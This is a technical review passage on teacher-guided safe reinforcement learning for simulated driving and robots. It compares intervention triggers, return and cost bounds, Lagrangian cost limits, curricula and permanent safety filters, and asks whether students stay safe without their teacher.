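A student can learn well from a mediocre teacher as long as it doesn't have to agree with the teacher at every step. If the teacher overrides every disagreement, or the student only copies, the teacher's weaknesses limit the student. A more tolerant rule has the teacher intervene only when the student's action would lead to a clearly worse outcome. In simulated driving, this rule let students outperform poor teachers and kept accident penalties low during training. There is much less evidence that the rule makes students safer when they drive alone.

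### Three kinds of bad teacher

An *unsafe* teacher has accidents itself. A *timid* teacher avoids accidents but is too slow. A *misplaced* teacher is competent in the environment where it trained but not in the student's. This is a risk whenever the teacher trained in a simulator or, as with the teacher of Huang and colleagues' lane-changing student, on another highway.

| Teacher | When it overrides single actions | When it shapes the whole policy |
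|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Its takeovers can cause accidents, and it accepts mistakes it would make itself | The student copies dangerous habits |
| Timid | It blocks good actions, so the student never finds out where they lead | The student copies the slowness |
| Misplaced | It steps in at the wrong moments or with the wrong action | The student copies habits that were safe only in the old environment |

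Students don't always inherit all of their teacher's errors. EGPO's students had less than half their teacher's safety cost, and the Frozen Lake teacher that never crossed the ice still helped its students cross. Unlike a student that only copies its teacher, both groups could also learn from another signal, either a penalty for interventions or the task reward.

### The overtaking problem

Xue and colleagues designed their 2023 method, *Teacher-Student Shared Control* (TS2C), for imperfect teachers. In their example, a car is stuck behind a slow vehicle, and the student would overtake but the teacher would follow. If the teacher intervenes at every disagreement, it takes control as soon as the student starts to pull out. The car never overtakes, so the student gets no data on what happens afterwards, even if its reward favours speed.

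EGPO's trigger responds the same way to pulling out into an empty lane and pulling out in front of a lorry if the teacher would do neither.

TS2C compares outcomes instead. Let Q^E(s, a) be the expected return if the car takes action a now and the teacher drives from then on, and let V^E(s) be the expected return if the teacher drives from the start. The teacher steps in when:

$$V^{E}(s)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\,Q^{E}(s,a)>\varepsilon$$

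The left side is the loss the teacher expects from letting the student choose the next action. The threshold ε is the largest loss the teacher accepts, 1.2 points in the driving experiments.

Suppose following the slow car is worth 50 points. If the student pulled out into an empty lane and the teacher then took over, the teacher would drop back behind the slow car, and the detour would lose half a point. This loss is below the threshold, so the student keeps control and can pull out a little further at the next step. If another car is already in that lane, pulling out may be worth only 20 points. That 30-point loss exceeds the threshold, so the teacher takes over.

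The trigger permits overtaking here only because each step loses few points. Q^E estimates the return if the timid teacher takes over after one step, so it leaves out most of what the student would gain by completing the manoeuvre. If pulling out lost 1.5 points with the teacher driving afterwards, the trigger would block it even if overtaking would earn 20.

The trigger also averages over the student's possible actions, so it can miss a rare dangerous one. In the earlier invented example, braking was worth 10 points, coasting 9 and swerving −40, and the teacher's mix of these actions averaged 9.39. A student that brakes 97% of the time and swerves 3% averages 8.5. The loss is 0.89, so with a threshold of 1.2 the teacher would leave this student in control.

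### What the return bounds promise

Let R_b be the expected return of the behaviour policy, R_E the teacher's expected return and β the weighted intervention rate from Theorem 3.2. For the value-based trigger, Theorem 3.4 states:

$$R_b \ge R_E-\frac{(1-\beta)\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

The proof adds up how much the pair loses at each step compared with the teacher alone. The loss is zero when the teacher acts and at most ε when the student acts. With discounting, a loss of ε at every step adds up to ε/(1 − γ). The factor 1 − β reduces this total because the student doesn't control every step, though strictly the factor should be the plain share of steps the student controls. Xue and colleagues leave the factor out in their appendix, which is safer.

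Theorem 3.3 covers a trigger based on disagreement. It limits the difference between the two returns in both directions:

$$|R_b-R_E| \le \frac{\sqrt{2}\,(1-\beta)\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{D}$$

Here r_max is the largest possible reward per step, and D is the largest difference between the teacher's and student's action probabilities that the trigger tolerates. Xue and colleagues write D as H − ε, where H measures how random the teacher's choices are and ε is now a threshold on log-probability. With the usual definition of H, D should be −H − ε, but the correction doesn't affect how the bound depends on γ.

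With γ = 0.99, the value-based bound multiplies its threshold by 100, while the disagreement bound has a factor of 10,000, or 100 squared. The square appears for the same reason as in the behaviour cloning bound. The value-based bound has only one factor of 100 because Q^E already includes an action's later consequences.

The comparison is less impressive than it looks because the thresholds have different units. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a return can't exceed 100, so a value threshold of 1, which allows a shortfall of 100, guarantees nothing. The threshold of 1.2 in the driving experiments allows a shortfall of 120 points, six times the bonus for reaching the destination.

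Theorem 3.3 also doesn't prove that a timid teacher limits its student's performance. With the same rewards, D = 0.01 gives a bound of about 1,414 when the teacher rarely intervenes, but no return can exceed 100. The bound falls below 100 only when D is below 0.00005. The overtaking example and the experiments are better evidence that a timid teacher limits its student.

### The cost bound and its price

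For safety, Xue and colleagues subtract η times the cost from the reward before calculating the teacher's values. Writing C_b and C_E for the expected total costs of the behaviour policy and the teacher, Corollary 3.5 follows from Theorem 3.4 by rearranging:

$$C_b \le C_E+\frac{(1-\beta)\,\varepsilon}{\eta\,(1-\gamma)}+\frac{R_b-R_E}{\eta}$$

Unlike EGPO's guarantee, this one doesn't assume a nearly perfect teacher. But it starts from the teacher's own cost, so it is weak if the teacher is unsafe.

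The last term raises the bound when the student and teacher together earn a higher return than the teacher alone. Suppose the teacher's cost is 0.5, ε = 0.1, η = 10 and γ = 0.99, and the teacher rarely intervenes. If the pair earns the same return as the teacher, the bound is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. If the pair earns 30 points more, the bound rises to 4.5. The extra reward need not come from dangerous driving, but the corollary doesn't rule that out.

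Raising η to 100 reduces the bound to 0.9. A crash then counts so heavily that an added 0.1% chance of one uses up the whole threshold, so the teacher would again block most overtaking. All of this concerns safety during training, because the bound describes the student and teacher together.

### Good, medium and poor teachers

Xue and colleagues tested TS2C in the same driving simulator as EGPO, again on new scenes. Their high, medium and low teachers were versions of a PPO driver saved at different stages of its training. A crash or leaving the lane added 1 to the cost. They repeated each experiment four times.

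TS2C's students converged within 200,000 steps with every teacher. Students trained with EGPO or importance advising did much worse with the medium and low teachers, whose performance clearly limited theirs. TS2C also had a lower training cost than either method. With the medium teacher, its students had lower training costs and performed better than students trained with SAC or PPO, which use no teacher.

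The intervention rate fell quickly under TS2C but stayed high under EGPO, where the teacher kept overriding actions that differed from its own. EGPO did particularly badly with a teacher trained by SAC. That teacher's choices were less random than the PPO teacher's, so it gave a low probability to more of the student's actions. A trigger based on how likely the teacher is to take an action can therefore become stricter without the teacher being any better at recognising danger.

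Students in TS2C learned from a penalty as well as from the teacher's guidance. The method subtracts a point from the student's reward for the step before each intervention, and removing this penalty noticeably hurt performance.

According to the paper's introduction, TS2C's students also had a lower cost at test time, but its results cover training cost, test reward and test success, none of which directly measures unaided safety. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Transfer from Simple to Complex*, measured test cost using their own version of TS2C in a simulated lane-changing task. Its safety cost was low during training but poor in tests. They suggest that heavy early intervention left the student with too few examples of its own mistakes.

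That comparison isn't decisive. Zhou and colleagues were promoting a competing method, they built their version on PPO instead of SAC, and each check during training used only two test drives. But the result is what one would expect if the teacher prevented accidents without teaching the student how to avoid them.

### When the value estimates are wrong

The bounds assume that Q^E is correct, but TS2C has to learn it. The teacher first drives for 50,000 steps with random noise added to its actions, and ten networks learn to predict the returns. The noise produces some unusual situations, but a teacher that always follows slow cars may rarely drive alongside one, which is where a student learning to overtake most needs an accurate estimate.

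If the estimated loss can be too low by up to δ, the guarantee must use ε + δ instead of ε. With γ = 0.99, an error of one point per step can therefore add 100 points to the possible shortfall. Overestimating the loss makes the teacher intervene needlessly, which again limits how well the student can perform, as with a timid teacher.

As a safeguard, TS2C lets the teacher take over when the ten networks disagree too much. This should catch many unfamiliar states, but networks trained on the same data can agree and all be wrong. Changing the disagreement threshold made little difference in Xue and colleagues' tests, so it is unclear how much this check contributed.

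There is also a gap between the cost bound and the experiments. Xue and colleagues describe a driving reward that counts speed, distance and arrival, with no deduction for crashes. The bound doesn't cover a trigger that uses only this reward, because such a trigger reacts to a likely crash only if the crash would also reduce progress.

In *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, Xue, An and Yan tested, among other methods, RLIF, which used a value-based trigger for interventions and penalised the student for each one. It scored between 89 and 95 in a simulated hopping task, but only between 12 and 21 in a running task. They attribute the low running scores to inaccurate value functions. Better teachers didn't raise these scores, and the lowest came with the best teacher.

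Using a teacher outside the environment it was trained in adds another source of error. Zhou and colleagues' method takes both the teacher and its value estimates from a simple simulator and uses them in a realistic one. Driving a kilometre takes fewer than 150 steps in the simple simulator and nearly 1,500 in the realistic one, so the estimates probably exaggerate how much a single step matters.

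Updating the estimates during training may help. *UniIntervene* trained its value function first and then froze it, while *UniIntervene++* keeps updating its estimates of when help is worthwhile. The newer method succeeded more often on real robot tasks, but the two also use different automated helpers, so the updating may not explain the whole gain. The comparison also didn't measure safety.

Even a perfect estimate of how well the teacher would do after an action can mislead a student that must continue alone. In chess, a move that is best for a strong program may leave a human player in a position too difficult to handle, so *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) recommends choosing advice by how well the human is likely to play afterwards. Likewise, a driving teacher could approve a narrow gap that it can get through but the student can't.

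### Imperfect people

Some theoretical work, including the 2026 paper *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, still assumes that the person helping knows the best policy. Teegavarapu and colleagues measured how far real people fall short of this. After a typical corrective action, their simulated robot was 3.16 times as far from its goal, in steps, as after the best available action. For recorded demonstrations, the figure was 1.91. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from success than before. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant.

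This is a good reason not to treat every correction as an example to copy, though it doesn't mean that the corrections were unsafe. Moving a robot arm away from a fragile vase, for example, scores worse on this measure. In simulations with teachers that always succeeded, most methods learned well, including human-gated DAgger. As the teachers got worse, the other methods fell further behind Teegavarapu and colleagues' method, which treats corrections as hints about what to explore.

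Xue, An and Yan go further and don't train the student on the person's actions. In their method, AGSA, a separate program decides when to ask for help, and the person takes over for a few steps. The person then judges whether the request was justified and whether this correction was better than the previous one. These judgements train the program that asks for help. The student receives a penalty of 1 for the action just before each handover.

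The first tests of AGSA used programs instead of people as teachers, with skill levels of about 20%, 50% and 100% of the best performance. The table gives the average scores of students acting alone on three simulated movement tasks, where 100 is roughly expert level.

| Teacher's level | DAgger | AGSA |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17 | 97 |
| 50% | 30 | 97 |
| 100% | 60 | 105 |

DAgger's scores depended heavily on how good the teacher was, while AGSA's hardly changed. But AGSA's simulated judgements came from the true rewards and value comparisons, so it had accurate feedback even when the teacher was poor.

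The test with real people measured both kinds of safety. Students with little or no driving simulator experience acted as teachers, and the researchers added random delays and changes of speed to make the job harder. Each method in the table trained for 20,000 steps. PVP favours the person's actions over the program's, and failure detection learns to predict when a person would step in.

| Method | Total cost during training | Unaided cost per drive | Unaided cost per 100 points of return | Unaided success rate |
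|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure detection | 66 | 1.92 | 2.7 | 0% |
| PVP | 64 | 6.05 | 3.5 | 17% |
| RLIF | 63 | 3.90 | 2.3 | 19% |
| AGSA | 51 | 5.78 | 2.2 | 40% |

AGSA had the lowest safety cost during training and by far the best success rate. But without the teacher's help, its students had nearly six collisions or departures from the road per drive, partly because they drove further than the others. Relative to return, their cost was about the same as RLIF's, so handling imperfect teachers better made the students more capable drivers but not clearly safer ones.

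## What must be added to guidance for the student to be safe alone?

A student can learn to be safe without the teacher only if its training contains some information about danger that the teacher's corrections don't hide. Researchers can penalise the student for needing correction, or add a limit on unsafe behaviour to its objective. They can also reduce the teacher's influence only as fast as the student's measured safety improves. If these methods aren't reliable enough, they can leave the safeguard on permanently, which protects the student but doesn't by itself make it safer.

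| Addition | What the student learns from it | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for causing interventions | Which of its proposals the teacher would override | A trigger that steps in at the right moments |
| Limit on cost | How much danger it may accept for a given reward | Costs that still occur while the teacher is protecting it |
| Withdrawal tied to measured safety | How to act in the states it reaches without help | A safe way to measure how it does alone |
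| Permanent safeguard | Nothing about danger, unless there is also a penalty | A safeguard that keeps working after training |

### A penalty for needing help

EGPO combines a penalty for interventions with other signals. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses the penalty as the student's only reward, giving −1 for the step before each intervention and 0 for every other step.

Their example is a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A student that copied this driver would learn to brake at the last moment, while one penalized for interventions should learn not to get into that position, because ordinary value learning passes the penalty back to earlier decisions. With a discount factor of 0.99, an intervention 20 steps from now lowers the value of the current action by about 82% of the penalty.

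The teacher therefore has to step in at the right times, but it doesn't have to act well. Luo and colleagues tested this in simulation by using one policy to supply the teacher's actions and a separate value function to determine when the student's action was bad enough to override. The table shows the students' scores with the weakest teachers, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert level.

| Task | Teacher's own level | Penalty, interventions after bad actions | Penalty, interventions at random | Human-gated DAgger |
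|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen | 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking | 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopping | 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

The students did worse when the researchers made the value function less accurate. On a real robot arm, with a person supervising, the method took about 20 minutes to learn to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, and then succeeded every time.

These tests measured task performance, not accidents. In the later driving test with inexperienced human teachers, RLIF's students were unsafe when they drove alone. One likely problem is that the penalty doesn't distinguish danger from other faults. If the teacher stepped in only for danger, a student that never moved would get a perfect score. The teacher therefore also has to step in when the student dawdles, which carries the same penalty as heading towards a wall.

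### When the penalty carries over

Wagener and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a student penalised for interventions will also be safe without them. Their method, SAILR, uses a backup policy as the teacher, written π^E here. Let Q̄(s, a) be the estimated probability of an eventual violation if the student takes action a and the backup policy acts from then on, with later violations discounted. The teacher takes over when:

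$$\bar Q(s,a)-\bar Q(s,\pi^{E})>\eta$$

The left side is the risk that the student's action adds over letting the backup policy act now. Suppose a car is already skidding and would crash 30% of the time even with the backup policy in control. If the student's action raises this to 31% and η is 0.02, the student keeps control. A trigger that blocked every action with a crash risk above 10% would take over at every step of the skid, although the teacher could hardly do better.

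For the student, an intervention means a penalty of 1 and the end of the run, much like the early endings in SOOPER's practice runs. The argument for unaided safety then has three steps:

1. Until the student first proposes an action that the teacher would block, it behaves the same with or without the teacher.
2. Its chance of a violation alone is therefore at most its chance with the teacher, plus the chance that it ever proposes a blocked action.
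3. If some permitted action is always available, the student can avoid every penalty. A student whose return in penalised training is within ε of the best possible can then propose a blocked action with a probability of at most about ε.

With accurate risk estimates, the resulting bound on the student's violation probability is:

$$\text{student alone}\;\le\;\text{backup policy alone}+\frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}+\varepsilon$$

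If the backup policy has a 1% chance of a violation, η = 0.0005, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.02, the student's chance of a violation is at most 1% + 5% + 2% = 8%. But ε = 0.02 is a very demanding requirement. Rewards can be as high as 1 per step, so returns can reach 100, and the student's return must be within 0.02 of the best return. Few researchers training a neural network could confirm that.

A larger penalty shrinks the last term of the bound, which is ε divided by the size of the penalty. With a penalty of 100, a student that falls 2 points short adds only 2% to the bound. But a larger penalty could also reduce performance more if the trigger blocks useful actions. If the best safe policy would trigger an intervention with a probability of 5%, a student that avoids interventions could lose about 5 points of return with a penalty of 1, and 10 points with a penalty of 100.

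Wagener and colleagues tested their students without the teacher. In one task, a simulated running robot, half-cheetah, earned reward for speed but had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. They compared a simple trigger, which predicted the height after the next action, with triggers that planned several steps ahead. Students with the simple trigger had no violations during training but were consistently unsafe alone. Students whose trigger planned ahead were consistently safe alone and had returns comparable to those of CPO, the algorithm with a cost limit.

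The suggested explanation is that the simple trigger broke the condition in step 3. Once the robot's body is moving upwards fast enough, every action may take it out of range, so the student can't avoid the penalty. The student may then do better by running fast, collecting 50 points and losing 1 at the end. A penalty for interventions therefore works only if the teacher steps in while the student still has a safe action.

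### The Lagrangian method

A limit on cost puts danger into the student's objective directly. The standard way to train under such a limit is the *Lagrangian method*, which turns the limit into a price. If R(π) is the student's expected return, C(π) its expected cost and d the limit, the method uses a combined score:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=R(\pi)-\lambda\,[\,C(\pi)-d\,]$$

The *multiplier* λ is the price of one unit of cost and can't go below zero. If a policy exceeds the limit, raising λ far enough can make its score as low as one likes, so a policy can keep a good score at every price only if it respects the limit. In practice, the program repeats three steps:

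1. It holds λ fixed and trains the student on the reward minus λ times the cost.
2. It measures the student's average cost.
3. It updates the multiplier with a step size μ:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\mu\,[\,C(\pi)-d\,]\big)$$

Suppose the cost limit is 5, and the student can drive a fast route with a reward of 10 and a cost of 8, or a slow route with a reward of 7 and a cost of 4. With λ = 0.5, the fast route is worth 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 6 and the slow one 5, so the student takes the fast route. Its cost is 3 above the limit, so with μ = 0.1 the multiplier λ rises to 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8. The fast route is now worth 3.6 and the slow one 3.8, so the student switches to the slow route.

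The slow route's cost is 1 below the limit, so λ falls to 0.7 and the student switches back. From then on it takes the fast route in one round out of four. Its cost averages 5 over many rounds, but if training stops in a fast-route round, the finished student has a cost of 8. Real students usually change more gradually, though Wagener and colleagues criticise such methods for being numerically unstable.

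Combining the method with a teacher creates another problem. If the teacher prevents every violation, there are none to measure, so λ falls to zero and the limit no longer affects what the student learns. Huang and colleagues avoid this by penalizing near misses, and Turchetta and colleagues by limiting the teacher's rescues as well as accidents.

### SRATRL: a teacher whose influence depends on cost

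SRATRL is the 2026 lane-changing method by Huang and colleagues. Its teacher learned on a different highway, where it received no reward for the task, only for distance covered. The student earns reward for speed and for getting close to the rightmost lane, and loses reward for collisions. Its cost depends on the distance to nearby vehicles:

$$c=\max\Big(0,\;1-\frac{\text{distance}}{1.2\ \text{seconds}\times\text{speed}}\Big)$$

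At 20 metres per second, a distance of 24 metres or more costs nothing, and a distance of 12 metres costs 0.5 per step.

As with SaGui's control switch, the teacher takes over for the rest of the run after a dangerous step. Here, a step is dangerous if its cost exceeds a threshold. After each round of training, the program compares the share of steps the teacher controlled with a reference rate, which was 5% in the best setting, and changes the threshold by half the difference. For example, if the teacher controlled 25% of the steps, the threshold falls by 0.1, so the teacher will step in sooner, while if it controlled 1%, the threshold rises by 0.02.

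This rule withdraws the teacher as interventions become rarer, but it also reinforces itself, because a higher threshold leads to fewer interventions, which raises the threshold again. A falling intervention rate may therefore reflect the higher threshold rather than a safer student.

The teacher also affects the student's value estimates. The critic learns to predict this target, where V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state:

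$$r+\lambda\,\log\pi^{E}(a\mid s)+\gamma\,V(s')$$

The logarithm penalises actions that the teacher would rarely choose. Its weight is the multiplier on cost, as in SaGui, so the teacher's preferences have more influence when the student is unsafe.

Finally, SRATRL reweights the steps the teacher controlled. The weight is the probability that the student would have chosen the teacher's action, divided by the probability that the teacher would choose it, kept within fixed limits. If the teacher brakes with probability 0.8 and the student with probability 0.2, the step has a weight of 0.25. This keeps training from relying too heavily on actions the student would rarely choose. It could also give less weight to the corrections an unsafe student needs most, since those are the actions it is least likely to choose, but the experiments suggest that the benefit outweighs this drawback.

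### What each part of SRATRL contributes

The researchers trained each student for 500,000 steps, then tested it in 100 drives per random seed. The medium-traffic results are identical to those Huang and colleagues report separately for the finished student, so the table appears to show how safely the students drive without the teacher's help.

| Method | Crashes per 100 drives in low, medium and high traffic | Cost per drive, medium traffic | Speed in m/s, medium traffic |
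|---|---|---|---|
| SRATRL | 1, 1, 2 | 0.11 | 21.8 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 5, 5, 6 | 0.68 | 20.3 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 6, 8, 9 | 1.69 | 20.8 |
| EGPO | 1, 3, 4 | 0.60 | 20.7 |
| Copy of the teacher, then further training | 2, 3, 5 | 0.84 | 20.5 |

Averaged over the three traffic levels, SRATRL's students crashed 75% less often than students trained with PPO and a Lagrangian cost limit. The crash ratios are so small that rounding alone would allow any reduction between about 62% and 86%. SRATRL's students also had the lowest cost for most of training, so the method improved safety during training too.

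The finished student crashed as rarely as its teacher, once per 100 drives in medium traffic, and drove faster, at 21.8 metres per second compared with the teacher's 18.8.

In another test, the surrounding cars followed paths recorded on an American highway. SRATRL's students crashed in 9 of 100 drives, compared with 15 for PPO-Lagrangian and 10 for the further-trained copy, so their lead over the copy had almost disappeared. Some of the extra crashes may have happened because the recorded cars can't brake for the student.

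Huang and colleagues also removed parts of the method. In the versions with a fixed intervention rule, the teacher's threshold no longer adapts to the student.

| Version | Crashes per 100 drives in low, medium and high traffic | Cost per drive, medium traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 1, 1, 2 | 0.11 |
| Without teacher-shaped values | 2, 2, 4 | 0.19 |
| Without reweighting | 3, 5, 5 | 0.14 |
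| Fixed intervention rule | 7, 6, 9 | 0.28 |
| Fixed rule, without teacher-shaped values | 13, 21, 24 | 0.44 |
| Fixed rule, without either | 37, 39, 34 | 0.75 |

When the researchers removed one part at a time, the adaptive threshold mattered most. The parts also compensate for each other. Removing the teacher-shaped values from the complete method added at most 2 crashes per 100 drives, but removing them from the version with a fixed rule added 6 to 15.

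The simplest version crashed nearly five times as often as SAC-Lagrangian, which had no teacher. So a student guided by a competent teacher with a poor intervention rule can end up much less safe than one trained without a teacher. No version kept the teacher and removed the cost limit, so the experiments don't show how much the limit contributed. Huang and colleagues also don't claim to guarantee that the student will stay within the limit.

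### Learning to do without rescue

Turchetta and colleagues designed Curriculum Induction on the assumption that nobody can rescue the student after training. They compare the student to a child learning to ride a bicycle with training wheels, which a parent later replaces with lighter protection. The teacher only needs to recognise dangerous states and move the student out of them, even if it can't perform the task itself.

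A rescue earns the student no reward. Training uses a version of the Lagrangian method, with one multiplier for the limit on real failures and another for the limit on rescues. If the student relies on rescue too often, the penalty for each rescue increases until the student stops doing so.

In their Frozen Lake task, the student crosses a 10 × 10 grid with holes in the ice and slips sideways on 20% of its moves. When the student gets too close to a hole, a *soft reset* returns it to its position one step earlier, while a *hard reset* returns it to the start. The soft reset allows one rescue per ten runs on average, and the hard reset allows none. The table shows falls during training and success when the student acts alone.

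| Training | Falls during training | Runs that reached the goal alone |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 3,076 | 77% |
| Soft reset one square from a hole | 0 | 85% |
| Soft reset two squares from a hole | 0 | 83% |
| Hard reset | 0 | 0% |
| Soft reset first, then hard reset | 0 | 96% |

A student that reaches the goal hasn't fallen, so students trained with the two-stage teacher fell in at most 4% of runs, compared with at most 23% for students trained without a teacher. The unguided students also trained under a limit on falls. Guidance therefore made students safer here both during training and on their own, whereas in Lunar Lander it made them safer only during training.

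Every guided student had a limit on rescues and some still failed, so the limit was not enough by itself. Students trained only with soft resets could recover from mistakes in a way that isn't possible on the real ice. Those trained only with hard resets never explored far enough to find the goal. The successful students found the goal under soft resets, then practised under conditions closer to the real task.

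This schedule needs thresholds for how high the student's return must be, and how rare its violations, before the program switches to the next stage. Turchetta and colleagues had the program find these thresholds by training 30 students one after another. None of those students fell during training, so on a real robot the main drawback would be the time this takes.

### Measuring safety before the teacher leaves

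Withdrawing guidance based on the student's measured safety requires a safe way to measure it. Turchetta and colleagues test the student between stages with the current protection still on, and count each time the protection triggers as a possible accident. Because the protection always steps in, the test can't show how the student would cope if a rescue didn't come.

The robot method *UniIntervene++* withholds help during test windows, in which the student must make enough progress along a demonstrated path without straying too far from it. Several passes in a row lengthen the next window, while straying or a safety interruption shortens it. In a ring-transfer task, the student's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its success rate in separate tests rose from 0% to 88%. Those tests measured only task success, so we don't know how safe the student is without help.

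Either kind of test needs many runs when accidents are rare. A student that crashes in 1% of its drives still has about a 5% chance of completing 300 drives without a crash. So 300 clean drives are reasonable evidence of a crash rate below 1%, but similar evidence for a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000. A program that withdraws the teacher after a few clean runs may be doing so only because the student was lucky.

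### Keeping the safeguard on

The alternative is to keep the protection in place permanently. Some researchers call such a safeguard a *safety filter*, and it works much like a post-posed shield. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) shows that a sufficiently permissive filter doesn't lower the performance a student can eventually reach. If the filter blocks only actions after which a violation is unavoidable, no safe policy needs those actions, so the best safe policy is still available.

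In experiments, students trained with a filter performed as well as unconstrained ones, and sometimes better. In one task, constrained policy optimization (CPO) earned substantially less reward with the same amount of training. Filters can also speed up learning, because the student spends no time exploring unsafe behaviour.

*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) takes a similar approach, with a filter that uses a model of the system to plan ahead. It covers several ways to penalise the student for corrections, including a constant penalty and one that grows with the size of the correction. Unlike earlier work that tries to phase the filter out, the paper focuses on the final performance of the student and filter together. Like the 2025 result, this supports keeping the filter but provides little evidence about how safe the student would be alone.

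A permanent filter has to be deployed with the robot, and it needs a sufficiently accurate model, working sensors and enough computing power to check every action in time. SAILR's more successful triggers in the half-cheetah task planned several steps ahead, which may be practical in a laboratory but too slow on a small robot.

The filter also needs a margin for errors in its model, and this margin rules out some safe actions. For example, a robot 60 centimetres wide that has to keep 20 centimetres from every wall can't use a doorway 90 centimetres wide, although it would fit with 15 centimetres to spare on each side. If the best route leads through that doorway, the proof of unchanged performance no longer applies.

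When the filter fails, only the student's own behaviour prevents accidents. Suppose a filter fails in one run out of 1,000, and a fleet of robots makes a million runs a year. In the 1,000 unprotected runs, the fleet will have about 300 accidents if the student's own accident rate is 30%, compared with about 10 if it is 1%. With the filter working, the two students might look equally safe, as the Snake students did with their shield on. Researchers should therefore test a student without its safeguard even if nobody plans to remove it.
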